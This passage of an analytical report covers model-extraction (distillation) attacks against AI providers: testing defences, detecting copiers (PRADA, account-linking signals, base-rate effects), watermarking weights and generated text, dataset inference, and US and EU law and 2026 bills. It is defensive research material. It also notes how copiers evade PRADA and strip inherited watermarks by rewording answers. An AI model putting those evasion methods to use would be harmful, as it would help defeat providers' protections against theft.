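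The tester should vary the number of questions and the number of queries separately. Libon and colleagues suggest basing the minimum number of queries on what an honest customer would need. If the proposed interface answers correctly 70% of the time, a customer who retries until the answer is right needs about 1.4 queries per question, so the tester should have at least that many. Hard questions take more retries, which raises the minimum. The maximum should be the number of queries a rival could afford.

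Testers should know how the defence works and be free to change their approach when it fails. Libon and colleagues cite a long record of machine learning defences that passed their designers' tests and then failed against attackers who adapted. Testers should also use students from more than one model family, because a student related to the teacher may learn more easily from the teacher's answers. One added feature undid antidistillation sampling, so the provider has to repeat the test whenever it changes what customers can send or receive.

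Confirming small differences between student models takes several training runs. On a 500-question test, chance alone can easily move the gap between two students by three percentage points. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat the smaller steps in their language results as a trend.

The provider should also run its customers' usual tasks through both interfaces, then compare the effect on customers with the effect on rivals in dollars. Suppose the change would delay a rival by half a month, worth $10 million at the earlier figure of $20 million a month. If worse answers drove away customers who supply 5% of a $30 million monthly margin, the provider would lose $1.5 million a month, and after seven months the change would have cost more than it saved.

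## Detecting copying and enforcing rights

Restrictions that apply to every customer make the service worse for honest ones, so a provider would rather save the harshest ones for accounts it has good reason to suspect. To do that, it must recognise copying from the queries while it is happening. A provider that notices too late may still be able to show that a rival's finished model came from its own, but it then has legal recourse only if the rival broke a law.

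### PRADA's test for unnatural queries

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA in 2018 to detect copiers who had few real images and made more by altering them. For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same customer that the model put in the same category. An ordinary customer's images differ by irregular amounts, and their distances roughly follow a bell curve. A copier's distances cluster at a few values because each alteration moves an image by a controlled amount. After about 100 queries, PRADA starts calculating a standard statistic, W, which is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve, and it raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

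The table shows how many queries three kinds of copier made before PRADA caught them.

| Target model | Threshold | False alarms | Random images, then a search for boundaries | Real images with small changes | Real images with larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

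The 0.1% in the last row excludes one kind of legitimate use, in which a self-driving car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Those images set off many false alarms at the 0.94 threshold, and Juuti and colleagues doubted that a provider could rely on PRADA everywhere.

The false-alarm rates also understate a customer's chance of being flagged. The researchers split each simulated customer's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks of 50 and counted the share of blocks that raised an alarm. At a threshold of 0.90, that share was 0.6% for the traffic-sign model. If alarms were independent, a customer with 120 blocks would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.994¹²⁰) of at least one. Alarms probably cluster in a few accounts, so the real share of customers flagged would be lower, but a provider that closed accounts after a single alarm would still lose many honest customers.

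Juuti and colleagues estimated that a copier who knew PRADA's test would have to send at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one to avoid detection. At Amazon's old price of $1,300 per million queries, sending ten extra per useful query would raise the cost of a 10,000-query attack from $13 to $143. PRADA also depends on copiers sending artificial images. The later attacks in *Knockoff Nets* and E³ used ordinary photographs, which give PRADA much less to detect.

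### Volume, repetition and linked accounts

Providers of language models look for patterns across many accounts because they can rarely tell the purpose of a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many customers might send such a prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

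Links between accounts are also evidence of copying. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. An honest company's accounts can look similar, since its employees may share a company card and its software may send the same prompt thousands of times a day. The signals are therefore more useful together than separately, and a reviewer should check how often each combination occurs among known business customers.

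A provider may detect a copying campaign while it is under way and still not stop it in time. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but counted over 13 million exchanges.

Resellers make detection much harder. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that sells access to Claude in China for as much as 70% to 90% below official prices. Its customers include students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some resellers keep prices low partly by selling logs of their users' conversations to model developers. These users are not trying to copy the model, so the provider could not detect the copying from their queries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also judges this route harder to stop than direct querying.

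A provider can look for signs of resale, such as an account that hundreds of people appear to share. Identity checks are less effective than they could be because, according to Uren, resellers forge documents and, if that fails, recruit real people in low-income countries to complete the checks in person.

### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Copiers are rare among a provider's customers, so a flag from even a very accurate detector is weak evidence that a particular customer is copying. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers are copiers. A test that catches all of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers will flag about 1,000 honest customers, ten for every copier.

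| Test | Copiers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all copiers, 0.1% false alarms | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches all copiers, 0.01% false alarms | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The 0.1% test, then a separate check that confirms 80% of copiers and 2% of honest accounts | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The separate check helps this much only if it uses different evidence. An honest business that triggers the first test by sending repetitive prompts will probably trigger a second test for repetition too, but a person who looks at the business's website and product may clear it quickly.

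Overall accuracy is useless here, because a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99% of these accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are copying also depends on how common copying is when the provider measures it. If a network of 20,000 fraudulent accounts joined the million, the same 0.1% test would catch all of them, and about 95% of the accounts it flagged would be copying. Once the provider had closed the network, that share would fall back to 9%.

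Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the provider does next. If each honest account brings in a margin of $500 a year, closing 1,000 of them costs the provider $500,000 a year, far less than the $20 million a month that a lead was worth in the earlier example. A provider that considers only its own finances might therefore accept those closures. But they would also hurt customers, some of whom may have built a business on the service. A temporary usage limit and a quick appeal would harm those customers less, though they would give a real copier more time.

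### Marks in the weights

The strongest evidence of stolen weights is the weights themselves. Uchida and colleagues showed in 2017 how to hide a message in a network while training it. The owner keeps a secret table of multipliers X, and each bit of the message is 1 if

Σ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise, where the wᵢ are weights from one layer. For example, multipliers of 1, −1 and 1 applied to weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 give 0.8, so that bit is 1. During training, an extra penalty pushes each sum towards the right sign. An unrelated model would match all of a 64-bit message by chance about once in 2⁶⁴ tries. In the paper's tests, the message survived fine-tuning and the removal of 65% of the weights.

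The owner needs the suspect's weights to read this mark, and a rival selling a hosted service is unlikely to hand them over without a court order. A surrogate won't carry the mark, because its developer trained new weights.

Other marks need only query access. Adi and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to give arbitrary labels to 100 abstract pictures. A model with ten categories would match about ten of the labels by chance, so a suspect that matches 90 almost certainly contains the owner's weights. But a surrogate trained only on ordinary photographs usually doesn't learn these labels. Jia and colleagues addressed this in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021) by making the network use the same internal features for the marked pictures as for its normal task. They could then identify surrogates with 95% confidence in under 100 queries, and the marked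 network's accuracy fell by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

Lukas and colleagues, however, later tested published methods of watermarking image classifiers and concluded that none was robust in practice (*How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, 2022).

### Marks in the answers

A provider can also mark a language model's text. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the service makes green ones slightly more likely. A student model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the owner collects T tokens of the suspect's writing, counts the green ones, G, and calculates

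z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If a watermark marks half the vocabulary as green, 5,200 green tokens out of 10,000 give z = 4, which a model that had not copied would reach about once in 30,000 tests. The same 52% in a 200-token answer gives a z of about 0.6, which is too low to be evidence of copying.

Sander and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). With access to the suspect model's weights, they could detect training on marked text with a p-value below 0.00001, even when only 5% of the training text was marked. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* uses a proxy student model to choose marks that a student is more likely to learn, and reports stronger evidence of copying for the same loss of answer quality. However, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the answers before training, or correcting the student's output afterwards, could remove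 the inherited mark completely, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the answers.

A rival's model can pick up a provider's watermark even if its developer never queried the provider's model, because people post answers from models such as Claude and ChatGPT all over the web and the developer may have collected them there. A provider could get more specific evidence by using a separate watermark key for accounts it already suspects. If that key's watermark later appeared in a rival's model, it would link the model to answers from those accounts, though not necessarily to whoever opened them.

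### Tests for shared training data

Maini and colleagues (2021) proposed a test called dataset inference that needs no watermark. Classifiers tend to place their training examples further from the boundaries between categories than new examples, and a surrogate inherits some of this pattern from the target. The owner checks whether the suspect model places the owner's private training examples further from its boundaries than similar examples the owner never used. In the published tests, 50 private examples were enough to identify a copy with over 99% confidence.

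Szyller and colleagues then found, in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), that the test could wrongly identify an independent model as a copy if its developer had used different data of the same kind. It could also miss a real copy if the copier changed how it was trained. False positives matter more in a commercial dispute, since rivals in the same market usually have data of the same kind.

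| Evidence | Stolen weights | Surrogate trained on answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the weights | Yes | No | The owner needs the suspect's weights |
| Unusual inputs with agreed labels | Yes | Sometimes, for small classifiers | Further training can remove it |
| Mark in generated text | Usually not | Yes, if the copier used the text unchanged | Marked text may come from the web |
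| Dataset inference | Yes | Yes, in the original tests | Can accuse independent models |

Text generated with stolen weights usually lacks the provider's watermark because the software that adds it, like the provider's filters, runs on the provider's server and isn't in the weights file.

### Legal rights in weights

A company that publishes its weights sets the conditions for using them in a licence. A competitor that accepts the licence and then violates its terms breaks a contract. That contract doesn't bind someone who gets the file elsewhere and never agreed to the licence, although copyright would if it covered the weights.

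Copyright protection for model weights is doubtful in both the United States and the European Union. US copyright protects creative choices rather than effort, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the author must be human. EU law similarly requires an author's own intellectual creation. Engineers make many choices when they set up a training run, but an automatic calculation produces the weights. The EU also gives database makers a separate right that protects investment in collecting data. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this right doesn't cover investment in creating data, which probably excludes weights.

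After LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, Meta used a US copyright takedown notice against a tool on GitHub for downloading them. The sender of such a notice only has to state that it owns the copyright, so the notice didn't settle whether weights are copyrightable.

Trade secret law gives a better claim over weights that a company has kept private. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU Trade Secrets Directive both protect information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An employee who sells the weights is liable, and so is a buyer who knows where they came from. Once the weights are widely available, the owner can still sue the thief but has little claim against people who download them innocently.

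### Legal rights in an architecture

Trade secret law also covers an unpublished design and the know-how around it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft over documents about the company's AI computing systems. A case against a rival is harder to make when employees have simply changed jobs. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025 over secrets that former xAI staff had allegedly taken. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because it contained too little about OpenAI's own conduct.

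Neither the American nor the European law stops a competitor from using a design it invented independently. A patent does, but the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months, which ends the secrecy. A company that publishes a paper first can still apply in the United States within a year, but in Europe it has usually lost its chance. Google applied for an American patent on the Transformer shortly before publishing the design in 2017, and received the patent in 2019. Patents are also hard to enforce against hosted models, because the owner can rarely see which architecture a competitor is running.

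### Legal rights in outputs

Providers rely mainly on their terms of service to stop customers from training rival models on outputs. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that American courts would enforce many of these terms. They found that model makers had suspended accounts for violations, but that none had sued for damages or an injunction.

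Federal copyright law can override a contract claim that resembles a copyright claim. The lyrics site Genius hid a pattern in its apostrophes, found the same pattern in lyrics that Google displayed, and sued for breach of its terms. Genius had good evidence of copying but didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and in 2022 an appeals court ruled that copyright law pre-empted its claim. AI companies could face the same argument, since they probably don't own copyright in their models' answers either. Other American courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts.

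Providers seem somewhat better off in the EU. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the EU's database rules don't prevent the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract, though national contract and competition law still apply. A company that buys conversations from a vendor has no contract with the provider in either place.

An American provider might also argue that mass querying takes a trade secret. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that collecting insurance quotes by computer could be trade secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote on a website. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came from a stored database that the defendants partly reconstructed, while a surrogate contains no such copy. The main American hacking law helps little against a customer with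 a valid account, since the Supreme Court held in 2021 that misusing information one is allowed to access does not by itself violate that law. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing computer-fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough against large, state-affiliated campaigns.

### American measures in 2026

Congress has considered filling the gap with sanctions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 15 April, would require the government to identify foreign entities that copy closed American models. The State Department would publish their names, and the president could block their property and transactions in the United States. Officials would also have to decide whether to add companies identified later to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them.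 The bill would not require proof of copyright infringement, because a provider's contractual rights would be enough.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo | Information sharing and best practices | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list and sanctions | Approved by a House committee on 22 April; still a bill in mid-November |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Legal defence for companies that share information on threats | Proposed by July |
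| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary federal standards | Proposed in October |
| Entity List additions over distillation | Limits on exports to named companies | None by mid-October |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the theft bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If it doesn't pass before the congressional term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. After passage, the government would have 180 days to complete its first assessment, which is longer than many leading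 models stay ahead.

The sharing bill addresses a more immediate problem for detection. A copier can spread its queries over several providers, but legal uncertainty discourages competitors from coordinating their responses, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks, but the institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

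Existing powers have done little so far. Uren recounts that in June the US government was reportedly about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that the government had still listed nobody over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, but the House Homeland Security Committee notes that the company has nevertheless released the most capable open model for cyberattacks to date. The committee's November report still recommends penalizing illicit extraction. Uren thinks action against particular companies is more promising than trying to dismantle the grey market, and Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba has American investors and operations. Those ties give Washington more leverage over Alibaba than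 over most other companies.

### How widely a rule should reach

The main objection to the theft bill is that it relies too heavily on private terms of service, which companies can change at any time and which may forbid different things at different companies. The Center for Data Innovation criticises the bill's definition of extraction as too broad for this reason. As introduced, the bill covers any foreign person, even one with no connection to China, who trains a model on a closed American model's answers in breach of its terms. It could therefore cover a European university that trains a small research model on answers it paid for.

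Sanctions could also affect products built on open models. Fine-tuning published weights isn't extraction under the bill, but if the president blocked transactions with Alibaba or Moonshot, American companies that use their models might have to stop buying hosting or support from them.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that policy can address distillation by focusing on illegitimate access to models. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) suggests a test that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities, with explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. It also recommends a public summary of the evidence against each company on the bill's list. The bill as introduced doesn't require this summary, and it forbids officials to publish a provider's confidential information without permission, so an accused company might never learn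 why it was listed.

| Case | Bill as introduced | Fraud plus systematic extraction |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company uses thousands of false accounts to train a rival | Covered | Covered |
| A European university trains a research model through its own account, against the terms | Covered | Not covered |
| A Chinese company buys other people's conversations from a vendor | Unclear, since the buyer sent no queries | Unclear, since the vendor committed the fraud |
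| A company fine-tunes a model with published weights | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrower test is better for research and easier to apply fairly, because investigators can check whether an account holder lied about its identity without guessing what it meant to do with the answers. It also fits the position of the federal agencies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that they accept distillation as a legitimate technique and object to account misuse and evaded controls. The narrower test is less effective against the trade in conversation logs. The bill's separate definition of fraudulent account networks would cover many foreign resellers, but covering their customers too would require a rule against knowingly buying the logs the resellers collected.
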